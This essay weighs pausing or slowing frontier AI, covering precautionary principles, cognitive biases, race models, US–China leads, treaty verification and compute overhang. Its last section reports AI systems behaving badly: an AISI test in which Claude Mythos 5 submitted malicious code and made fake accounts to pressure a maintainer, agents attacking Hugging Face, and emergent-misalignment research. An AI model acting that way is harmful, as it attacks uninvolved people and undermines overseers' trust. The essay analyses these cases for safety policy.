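Some people want a general rule for poorly understood dangers. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a weak version of the precautionary principle, under which governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This allows them to act before the evidence is complete, but gives them little guidance on what to do. A strong version forbids any activity that might cause serious harm until there is proof that it is safe.

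The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including the precautions themselves. Powerful AI might kill everyone, so the principle forbids building it. But the principle also forbids a ban, which might leave people to die of diseases that AI could have cured, or leave humanity without a defence against an engineered pandemic. Even doing nothing is forbidden, since that might also cause serious harm. Sunstein thinks the principle seems useful only because people notice some dangers and overlook others, especially familiar ones.

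In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to repair the precautionary principle by restricting it. He would have people choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, but only under three conditions taken from John Rawls: they lack reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options have outcomes they could not accept. He also required the threats to be realistic, so that people don't have to guard against every disaster they can imagine.

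This avoids Sunstein's objection, because the principle no longer applies to everything. Whether it applies to AI depends on who is choosing. Someone who is content with an ordinary lifespan and expects humanity to survive a ten-year pause may well meet all the conditions. A dying patient doesn't, because waiting guarantees them nothing better than an early death, and the possible gain from AI matters enormously to them. Permanent relinquishment is harder to defend this way than a pause, because its worst outcome includes extinction from some other cause.

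Daniel Steel keeps more of the original principle in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He says each version must specify how serious the harm must be, how much evidence there must be for it, and what precaution to take. He also requires consistency, meaning that a version must not rule out the precaution it recommends. Suppose a version prohibits anything with a scientifically plausible way of causing human extinction. It prohibits powerful AI, but it would also prohibit a ban on powerful AI if there were a scientifically plausible way for the ban to cause extinction.

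It is hard to see how a ten-year pause would lead to a catastrophe, though it might do so by driving research into secret military projects. A ban lasting thousands of years could more easily lead to one, because it might prevent people from stopping an engineered pandemic. Steel's version therefore supports a temporary halt more readily than a permanent one. An advocate of a permanent ban could demand stronger evidence before the rule applies, but would then have to show that the evidence for an AI catastrophe meets the higher standard while the evidence for the other dangers does not.

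### Do people favour inaction for bad reasons?

The intuition that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it might also be a mistake. Psychologists use the term "omission bias" for the tendency to prefer harm from inaction over equal or smaller harm from action.

Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron studied this question in *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990). Participants imagined a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent the flu but could itself kill some children. They then gave the highest vaccine death rate they would accept for their own child. Vaccination would make the child safer at any rate below 10 in 10,000, but many participants set a much lower limit, averaging about 5 in 10,000. With that limit, they would refuse some vaccines even though refusing left the child with up to twice the risk of death.

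Later research is more mixed. In *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decisions* (2003), Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb questioned the design of the earlier experiments, and found no general bias against vaccination when they used different questions. In *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), Yeung, Yay and Feldman combined 21 samples and found a moderate average preference for omissions, a little under half a standard deviation (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). The preference was stronger when people judged morality and blame than when they made decisions. There were some signs that journals had favoured positive results, but the effect remained after most corrections for this.

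The vaccine case is good evidence of a mistake because the same child faces both dangers, so refusing the vaccine doesn't protect anyone else. Launching powerful AI is partly similar, since most people would face both the danger of the launch and that of dying without a cure. But the balance between these dangers differs from person to person. A launch that helps the old may threaten children who could have expected another 70 years, and reluctance to endanger them isn't obviously a bias.

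People also tend to prefer whatever they already have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a study of electricity customers in California, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Each customer chose between six combinations of price and reliability, including their existing one. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% kept it and only 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3% kept it and only 5.8% chose the reliable one. Unless the two groups happened to have opposite tastes, many customers were choosing what was familiar.

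Wording can have a similar effect. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked participants to choose between two plans for a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the safer plan was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble. When the same plan was described as letting 400 people die, only 22% did. People may likewise give too little weight to deaths that powerful AI could prevent because they think of a cure as a missed gain rather than of the deaths as losses. However, Kamm's driver gives us reason to doubt that framing harms as gains or losses explains the whole distinction between doing and allowing harm. The five passengers and the person in the road all stand to lose their lives, yet it still seems wrong to run that person over.

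### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord propose a test for bias towards the status quo. People who think it would be bad either to increase or to decrease something need to explain why the present amount is about right. Their main example is human intelligence. Many people oppose raising it by genetic means, and few would want to lower it either, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had left it at the ideal level.

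The test also applies to the date when powerful AI arrives. Suppose it is on course to arrive in 2030. Someone who wants a five-year pause would presumably be sorry to see it arrive in 2025 instead, and passes the test because they consistently think later is better. People who oppose both slowing AI down and speeding it up fail the test unless they can explain why competition between companies would produce the best date. The models in the previous section do have a best date, but nothing in them makes it match the date companies are heading for.

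The test is harder for people who want AI to stay as capable as it is now. If they wouldn't also like to go back to the models of 2020, they have to explain why the right place to stop is the level AI had reached when they considered the question. Someone who wanted to stop in 2020, is glad that nobody did, and now wants to stop in 2026 has particular reason to suspect that they are biased.

But there is a good answer if the next step is irreversible. The person can be glad of AI progress so far and still be right to stop, even if present AI isn't ideal, because stopping keeps the option of going further later. The test compares how good things would be with a little more or a little less of something, so it can miss the value of keeping that option, and it works badly if a small increase takes people past a point of no return.

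Bostrom and Ord accept that people can justify the status quo by showing that a change has high transition costs or that its possible losses outweigh its possible gains. They also say that the reversal test is less decisive for very large changes, and powerful AI would be one of the largest. Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that the test is useful in fewer situations than they think, and that they miss a way of meeting the burden of proof.

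Bostrom and Ord have a second version, the double reversal test, for cases where people cite risk or transition costs. Suppose a discovery would bring powerful AI forward by five years, and governments agree on rules that delay it by the same amount. The discovery then turns out to be worthless, so the rules will make AI arrive five years later than it would have without either. Anyone who supported the rules and would keep them has a strong reason to support similar rules today, even without such a discovery, while someone who would repeal them needs to explain why the original date was better.

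The test could equally support speeding AI up. Suppose an earthquake destroyed several chip factories, governments paid for extra research to make up the lost time, and the factories then recovered unexpectedly fast. Someone who would let AI arrive early in that case has reason to favour such spending now. But someone who welcomed the delay would never have agreed to the extra research, so the test gives that person no reason to speed AI up.

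Both versions apply only to judgments about consequences. Bostrom and Ord leave open whether there are moral limits on how people may bring about good consequences, and they mention the distinction between acting and allowing as one possible difference between their scenarios. A person could therefore accept that an earlier launch would have better results on average and still object that the developer has no right to risk killing people who haven't agreed to the risk.

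## Does one party's restraint achieve anything if others go on building?

A developer might stop building because it agrees that nobody has the right to gamble with other people's lives. But its rivals would carry on, and everyone would face much the same danger from an AI that somebody else built. For this reason, some people who fear the technology conclude that they should build it themselves.

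### The argument for staying in front

One argument is that if AI is coming anyway, it is better for careful people to build it first. Dario Amodei and Anthropic are the best-known proponents. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called humanity's passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) added that not building it either deprives people of the benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

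A careful company might also improve its rivals' practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety techniques that others can copy, and good practices attract researchers whom other companies want to hire. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in that practice.

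Some invented numbers help to test the argument. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a careful developer finishes first and 30% if one of its rivals does, and that the careful developer has a 40% chance of finishing first if it takes part. Taking part then lowers the overall risk from 30% to 26%. But an extra competitor may also make everyone hurry, which leaves less time for safety research. If that research removes a tenth of the risk each year, losing 16 months of it would bring the risk back to 30%. At the faster rate in Gan's main scenario, 64% a year, losing less than two months would have the same effect.

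So the argument needs a large gap in safety between the careful developer and the rest, and only a small effect on the speed of the race. The evidence for either is thin. Amodei admits that Anthropic's models have been involved in incidents like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face, though he calls them less severe. He also accepts that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and that a company can set a good example without leading, though a less powerful one. A company could therefore keep part of the benefit and do less to speed up the race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei could still be right, but his account of Anthropic's influence isn't independent evidence of that influence.

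The belief that others would go on building regardless can be self-fulfilling. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk has indicated he joined the race because he thinks superintelligence would arrive even without him. If every company reasons like this, each is right about the others, even if all of them would rather stop together. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Amodei agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Musk and Sam Altman responded favourably, although ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that the industry as a whole was split. Rendall and colleagues think China doesn't yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. The prediction that others will build it anyway may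 therefore be fair if one company quits, but wrong if a large part of the field offers to stop.

### Models of a race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of such a race. Each team has some level of ability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus care finishes first. The probability that its AI is safe equals the care it took.

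How much care can the leader afford? Suppose the teams know each other's abilities. Let $\Delta$ be the leader's lead and $s$ its care. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between them. The follower can win by cutting its care to just under $s-\Delta$, which is worth about $s-\Delta$ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets $(1-e)s$. The follower therefore has no reason to cut corners as long as

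$$(1-e)\,s \ge s-\Delta, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

Suppose full care takes a year and the leader is three months ahead, so $\Delta$ is 0.25. If the follower thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, then $e$ is 1 and the leader can take only three months of precautions, which leaves a 75% chance of disaster. If the follower values the leader's success half as much as its own, the leader can take six months. If it values the leader's success at least three-quarters as much as its own, the leader can take the full year. The leader can therefore delay for longer than its lead if its rival thinks losing is less bad than a disaster. If an American government promised to share the benefits of powerful AI with China, and China believed it, America would gain time for precautions in this way.

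Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger tends to grow with the number of teams and, more surprisingly, with how much teams know about each other's abilities. But teams in their model choose only once, so they can't respond to what others do. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), teams can watch each other as the race goes on.

In this newer model, two firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can't start again. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Advancing the frontier risks a disaster that permanently ends all profits, and that risk disappears once the leader stops. At every moment, a firm compares how fast further progress would raise its profits with the yearly risk of disaster.

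An example makes the result easier to follow. The numbers are invented, but the form is one that Fudenberg and Koh use. The firms divide a market of fixed size, and firm 1's share after the two have spent $t_1$ and $t_2$ years advancing is

$$\frac{e^{0.6t_1}}{e^{0.6t_1}+e^{0.6t_2}}.$$

A one-year lead gives a firm 65% of the market. When the firms are level, pulling ahead raises a firm's profits at a rate of 30% a year. The yearly risk of disaster starts at zero and rises by ten percentage points every year, so it reaches 30% after three years.

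At that point a firm would want to stop even if its rival had already stopped. Each firm knows that if it stops, the other will see this and stop too, so neither has any reason to go further. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this is the upper limit for any equilibrium if the firms are rational and see each other's decisions at once. The lower limit is the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never started, which here is after 1.6 years. The chance of disaster is 13% at the lower limit and 36% at the upper one. If both firms race to the upper limit and survive, each has half the market, as it did before the race.

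This suggests that one firm's restraint can do some good even when the other firm doesn't copy it. If one firm in the example never starts, the other stops after 1.6 years, when it has 73% of the market and little more to gain. This lowers the risk of disaster for everyone from as much as 36% to 13%, but leaves the firm that held back with 27% of the market instead of half. The result depends on Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that a firm gains proportionally less from further progress when its rival is far behind. A leader that expected to dominate the world after one more step might push even harder.

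The limits also depend on how quickly firms notice that a rival has stopped. If they notice too slowly, racing until disaster strikes can be an equilibrium, because rivals won't respond in time to a firm that stops. If they notice quickly enough, they always stop eventually. But each firm prefers to stop second, so they may overshoot the upper limit, by less if they notice faster.

Trust matters too. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case where the danger is already so high that each firm would stop if the other did, but each suspects the other is a type that never stops. Every equilibrium ends in disaster when trust is low, while two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever when it is high. In between, both outcomes are possible, and better monitoring can at first make things worse, because it lets a firm wait safely for the other to stop first. Knowing more about a rival therefore doesn't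 always help, in this model or the earlier one. Being able to confirm quickly that the rival has stopped helps most.

The firms in *Racing to Ruin* care only about their own profits, so they accept more risk than the rest of humanity would want. The paper also treats the danger purely as a step risk. A dangerous AI model that stays in use after development stops would be a state risk, which the firms would still have to deal with.

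### How large are the leads?

Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The gap has hardly changed since then, according to scores from the research group Epoch AI's index that a commenter compared in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026). The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026, scored 162, a level that an American model first passed on 23 April. Such comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, so either country could be further along than it appears.

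The gap in computing power is much wider. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the overall American advantage at about nine to one and considers it a lead of several years.

Parrack argues that the United States could slow down without falling behind. One leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The American company could match the Chinese company's pace of research with less than a third of its own computing power and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

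Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose something similar for the AI Futures Project. Companies would publish how they use their computing power, auditors would check the figures, and a cap would limit the share spent on making models more capable. In their example disclosure, that research takes 64% before any cap. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. If a capped American company had 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese rival that went on spending 64%, it would have about four-fifths as much for this research as the rival and would slowly lose ground.

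This advantage could disappear if China pools its computing power while American companies keep theirs separate, if export controls on chips fail, or if a Chinese company steals the best American model. Parrack thinks American companies are not on track to protect themselves against a foreign government, and sees having time to fix this as a benefit of slowing down.

A country with a ninefold advantage in computing power can slow down and still use its extra chips to stay ahead for years. If it stops, it can't use those chips for research at all and has only its existing lead of months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long". Even Gan's plans, which delay each advance by at most 12 months, could last longer than a six-month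 lead.

### Stopping together

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would start with the United States and China. The two countries would run it through a joint council and bring in others by offering security and access to AI, or by imposing sanctions if the offers failed. Its main rules would limit the scale of training, the research developers may do and where they may keep chips.

| Activity | Rule |
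|---|---|
| Training with more than $10^{24}$ operations | Prohibited |
| Training with between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than $10^{22}$ operations | Allowed without approval |
| Research that advances towards superintelligence or helps people evade the treaty | Prohibited |
| Keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, together | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

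Verification relies on advanced AI needing thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Governments would track new chips from the factory and look for existing ones through sales records, power consumption, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Inspectors would have constant physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could report what each chip was doing.

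The limit of 16 chips is fairly strict. Nvidia's H100 AI chip can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second. Sixteen chips, each running at half that speed, would take about four years to reach the prohibited scale, though only two weeks to reach the scale that requires approval. To cheat on a useful scale, someone would have to hide many such clusters and make them work together, or find methods that need far less computing power.

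Scher and colleagues worry about three threats to the treaty. A member might run a secret project. A country outside the treaty might keep building, and they expect the next closest country to catch up within a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped. Researchers might also improve algorithms until a permitted training run produced a dangerous system, which is why the treaty restricts research as well as chips. The treaty's last resort is to "disrupt ASI development if needed", which could mean confronting a country that never agreed to the rules.

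Scher and colleagues believe the treaty was technically workable when they wrote it, but they admit that the political will was missing. They also admit that under the treaty the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and people would lose useful AI.

Some preparation is possible without any agreement to stop. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls for an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and equipment that would let governments halt AI if they decided to. The American think tank IFP wants the United States to use its talks with China to prepare verification measures. Stan (2026) reports in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* that the American government planned to propose a joint warning system for AI incidents. Such a system might provide the quick, reliable information that firms in *Racing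 to Ruin* need before they dare to stop.

Barnett and Scher also consider restraint without agreement, where countries keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. They expect less danger from runaway AI than in a race, but a high risk of war. The arrangement would last only while each side could see and reach the other's projects. A country that moved its research to a well-hidden site might escape the threat, or provoke an attack.

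### Amodei and the AI Futures Project

Amodei writes that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it ever stopped believing that this could be done safely. He wants companies to slow down instead, and hopes for some coordination with China while the United States keeps its controls on chip exports.

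The AI Futures Project would have the United States pause first. Lifland recommends halting AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate a slowdown. The treaty by Scher and colleagues is one of the deals he has in mind. The United States would resume only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race. It would then proceed as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

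Amodei's fear of authoritarian states is a strong objection to a pause that continues whatever China does. It is a weaker objection to Lifland's plan, which includes a way to resume. But if American developers stop completely and the Chinese keep going, the American lead may be gone after six months, and the first American–Soviet talks on limiting nuclear missiles lasted two and a half years. For the plan to work, negotiators would have to move far faster than that, or China would have to slow down while they talked.

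A pause could also make an agreement more likely. In *Racing to Ruin*, low trust leads to disaster because each side suspects the other can't stop, and an American pause would be good evidence that the United States can. It would be weaker evidence than a stop in the paper's model, because firms in the model can't resume. China might also wait to see whether the Americans were bluffing, and gain ground in the meantime.

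The benefits of AI are a reason against any pause, including one that everybody joins. This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement at Davos that he would prefer a joint pause and thought it better for the world. Perhaps he has changed his mind, or is considering only pauses that China would not join. How much the lost benefits matter depends on the length of the delay, as the earlier models showed.

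The deepest disagreement is about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks that even one or two extra years of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. A country with a six-month lead and far more computing power might gain that much time without China's help. Lifland doesn't think people are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI helping in the research. If he is right, the United States can't gain enough time alone and will probably need some deal with China, however unpromising that looks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sides with Lifland on the state of the evidence. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

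The steps Amodei proposes would delay AI progress by much less than a year. He suggests that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait. If that commitment lasts throughout the period of rapid progress, Lifland expects it to delay the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had earlier compared Amodei to a driver going 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 50. After seeing the 14-day figure, he changed the 50 to 85. The comparison assumes that careful steering could not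 avoid the cliff at that speed, which Amodei denies.

### What would enforcement take?

The drawbacks of making everyone stop came up on a panel in New York in November 2026. *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. Companies could still sell access to existing models and develop narrow ones, such as voice models or DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. They would use the time to make their systems more reliable and secure. Hendrycks said he used to prefer narrow technical rules, but companies had blocked them for years. Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcing a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state".

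Hodak's claim seems exaggerated at first when applied to the pause Hendrycks described. Inspectors would have to watch large data centres, which use enormous amounts of power and are hard to hide. Even the stricter limit proposed by Scher and colleagues, sixteen H100s, would not affect ordinary people's computers, since that many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

But Hodak's worry is more serious if the restrictions are indefinite. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a system that once took $10^{24}$ operations to train would take about $10^{21}$ after ten years, and 16 H100s could train it in a day and a half. Governments would then have to lower the limit until it covered fairly ordinary equipment, or stop people from discovering better methods. Partly for this reason, Scher and colleagues propose restricting research and checking compliance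 through interviews and whistleblowers. Watching what researchers investigate and publish is much closer to what Hodak fears than counting chips is.

The amount of surveillance a pause requires depends on how long it lasts and how well governments can slow the improvement of algorithms. Governments could probably enforce a pause of two or three years mostly by monitoring data centres and chip factories. A permanent ban would be far more intrusive, and whoever enforced it would hold a great deal of power. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but think the present course creates more, since governments could use advanced AI for mass surveillance and propaganda. The Toda Peace Institute would give the power to restrict dangerous systems to a body that works with the United Nations and has wider legitimacy than a coalition of democracies. That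 might make abuse less likely, but countries that distrust each other would find it harder to agree on quick action.

### When restraint buys time

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that without an agreement, the delay one party's restraint can achieve depends on how fast China would progress if American companies slowed down. Some Chinese progress comes from China's own chips, data and researchers, and some comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use this reliance to argue for the United States slowing down alone, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to copy or steal.

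Suppose that the leader would need $D$ months to build powerful AI and is $L$ months ahead. If it stops for good and the follower continues at a fraction $f$ of its former speed, powerful AI arrives later by

$$\frac{L+D}{f}-D$$

months. The table uses a lead of six months and assumes that the leader would have finished in twelve.

| Follower's speed after the leader stops | Powerful AI arrives after | Delay |
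|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 18 months | 6 months |
| Three-quarters | 24 months | 12 months |
| Half | 36 months | 24 months |

A single company can usually delay powerful AI by less than a government can. If its closest rival is one month behind and doesn't slow down, stopping delays powerful AI by one month. If the company isn't in the lead, stopping may cause no delay at all, unless it persuades others to follow. A government can stop all the companies in its country at once, so the delay can be as long as the country's lead over other countries.

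The value of a delay depends on who finishes and what they have learned by then. Suppose a careful leader would run a 50% risk of catastrophe, and its less careful rival would run a 60% risk at the same date. The leader quits, which delays powerful AI by six months, and the rival uses all the safety research that people do in that time. If research removes 64% of the remaining risk each year, the rival's risk is 36% when it finishes, so quitting has made everyone safer. If research removes only 10% a year, the rival's risk is 57%, and quitting has mainly handed the project to a more reckless developer. With a two-year delay, even the slower research lowers the rival's risk to 49%, just below the leader's original 50%.

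The leader could also pause for six months and resume just before its rival catches up. It would then finish first, with a risk of 30% if research is fast and 47% if it is slow, which is better than either quitting or not pausing. But it would have to know its rival's progress accurately, and it would finish with almost no lead. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, a developer has the least room for caution when its lead is that small.

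## Would a pause end, and what would follow it?

A country that pauses for six months and resumes just before a rival catches up has planned the end of its pause, but many proposals leave the end open. Some critics fear that a longer pause would end in a burst of progress too fast for anyone to control, and others fear that it would never end. The two fears partly conflict, because a burst needs the money, chips and researchers that a very long pause would drive away.

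### Overhang

If governments banned only the largest training runs, manufacturers would keep improving chips, which people also use for games, science and running existing AI models. Researchers would keep finding methods that reach the same result with less computing power and testing them on small models, while the largest models stayed the same. When the ban ended, a company could combine the better chips and methods, and its first large run would produce a much stronger model than any before it. People who study AI call this unused potential an *overhang*. *Cruxes for overhang*, an analysis by the research group AI Impacts, gives two conditions for a burst of progress. The restriction has to end suddenly or someone has to evade it, and progress has to be able to catch up with where it would have been.

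In 2023, the AI researcher Nora Belrose used overhang as an argument against a pause. According to the figures quoted in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, the campaign group PauseAI's list of answers to its critics, the computing power a given sum buys doubled every two and a half years from 2006 to 2021. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause.

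Better methods matter far more. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient every year, so that a given result soon takes a sixth of the computing power. If a company spends as much on its first run after a three-year ban as on its last run before it, the new run is worth

$$6^3 \times 2^{3/2.5} \approx 216 \times 2.3 \approx 500$$

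times as much computing power.

A 500-fold jump is less alarming than it sounds, because it equals about two years of ordinary progress. If the computing power used in training doubles every six months and algorithms improve sixfold a year, the effective total grows 24-fold a year. After the three-year ban, AI would be about one year behind where it would otherwise have been, and it would have made two years of progress in a single training run. The jump would be larger if companies had kept adding chips during the ban to serve their customers and could then switch them to training.

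Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and public estimates of training compute have typically been too high. If training runs have been growing more slowly than people thought, a 500-fold jump amounts to more than two years of ordinary progress. A ban only on large training runs would also leave the main source of progress unrestricted.

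But Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to try out ideas, so a pause that limited it would probably slow the search for better methods too. The table shows how much this would matter, with half speed meaning each year of the ban brings only six months' worth of improvement.

| During a three-year ban | Jump in effective computing power | Equivalent in ordinary progress |
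|---|---|---|
| Methods and chips improve at full speed | 500-fold | 2 years |
| Methods improve at half speed, chips at full speed | 34-fold | 13 months |
| Methods improve at a quarter of full speed, chips at half | 6-fold | 7 months |
| Neither improves | None | None |

Which row is realistic depends mostly on what people ban. Lifland wants to halt AI research and development, and Irving describes a company pause that could cover small-scale research on capabilities as well as large training runs. Either would leave a smaller overhang than a ban on large runs alone. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, expects methods to improve more slowly if a pause leaves fewer people working on them with less computing power. AI systems that do research themselves could instead make methods improve faster.

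Better training methods would also weaken a fixed limit during the ban, as they would under the proposed treaty. PauseAI would forbid general models that take more than $10^{25}$ operations to train, but if methods improve sixfold a year, a run of about $5 \times 10^{22}$ operations could produce the same model after three years. Using an earlier, slower estimate of this improvement, Carlsmith calculates that if the leader stopped, a group with a tenth of its computing power could catch up in a little over two years. At the sixfold rate, it would take about 15 months. Carlsmith suggests tightening the limit over time, and thinks this could work for at least a few years but doubts it could work for decades.

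### Would the later transition be safer?

A sudden jump in capability is dangerous because people lose the chance to learn in small steps. If each model is only slightly stronger than the last, Belrose argues, researchers can use well-tested older models to help align the new one, and they have time to correct what goes wrong. With a model two years ahead of anything they had studied, they would have much less help from older models and much less time to fix problems.

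This has to be weighed against the safety research done during the pause. In the earlier example, launching today carries a 50% risk of catastrophe. Three years of research would lower that to 36% if it removed a tenth of the remaining risk each year, or to about 2% if it removed 64% each year. If the jump then doubled the remaining risk, slow research would leave it at 73%, much worse than launching today, while fast research would leave it at about 5%, making the pause clearly worthwhile. Nobody knows how much danger a jump would add, but overhang is a strong objection to a pause only if safety research is slow or the jump is very dangerous.

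Governments could also lift a ban in stages. Belrose doubts that politicians would manage a planned schedule, and says that even if they did, the computing power people could legally use would grow faster than it would have without a pause. That is true if AI catches up completely with its old trend. Governments could instead let models improve at the old rate but stay behind that trend, which would require enforcing limits for years after announcing that it was safe to build again. PauseAI would reduce the problem from the start by also pausing relevant improvements in chips.

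A schedule would not help if the ban collapsed. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. Within two months of resuming, the Soviet Union had set off the most powerful bomb in history. An AI pause that ended in a war, or because one country caught another cheating, might end the same way, with everyone rushing ahead instead of following a plan.

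Such bursts seem to be rare in ordinary industries. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* reports a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for a pause with an outside cause, followed by rapid catch-up. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the war and did not properly resume until 1963. In the meantime, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, and once somebody put one in a car, the record rose very fast for two years. It never quite returned to its old trend before stalling again.

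One reader of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* suggested the treaties that limited warship building between the world wars as an example. By that reader's count, the United States entered the Second World War with the equivalent of about seven large aircraft carriers and had about eight times as many by 1945. But a reply argued that a war with Japan would have led to a huge building programme with or without the treaties. The figures for total tonnage also turned out to be unreliable, and they show no similar growth for most of the other great powers.

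This history is only moderately reassuring. Shipyards and car makers have to build each new machine, but an AI company that still had its data centres could start a large training run soon after a ban ended, then copy the trained model as often as it liked. Another reader argued that AI's past contains many small overhangs, because new hardware has repeatedly let researchers beat old records with methods that earlier machines couldn't run.

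### Learning from models that stay the same

Belrose's other main argument was that a pause would damage alignment research. Researchers improve a model by watching how it misbehaves, trying a correction and seeing whether it works. A ban in 2023 would have limited them to models no stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, which Belrose thought people could already align pretty well. Belrose added that the methods that turned raw language models into useful assistants had improved alignment and capability together, so it may be impossible to halt one while the other advances.

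Evidence from later models supports part of this. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When testers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often, even though it often said such an attack would be harmful when asked separately. GPT-4 could hardly have carried out such a campaign, so researchers studying only GPT-4 for three years would probably have missed the problem. But the incident also counts against Belrose's view that alignment was already going well, because GPT-4's sensible answers to ethical questions were weak evidence of how a stronger model would act.

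Other problems appear in strong models first but are easy to study in weak ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, and found that it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect in a model with half a billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Researchers could have learned about this effect during a pause, if they had thought to look for it.

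It is less clear whether corrections carry over. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which cut the models' own misbehaviour on a quite different test to about zero. Training them on cases like those in the test improved their scores on it but not their results in separate audits. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

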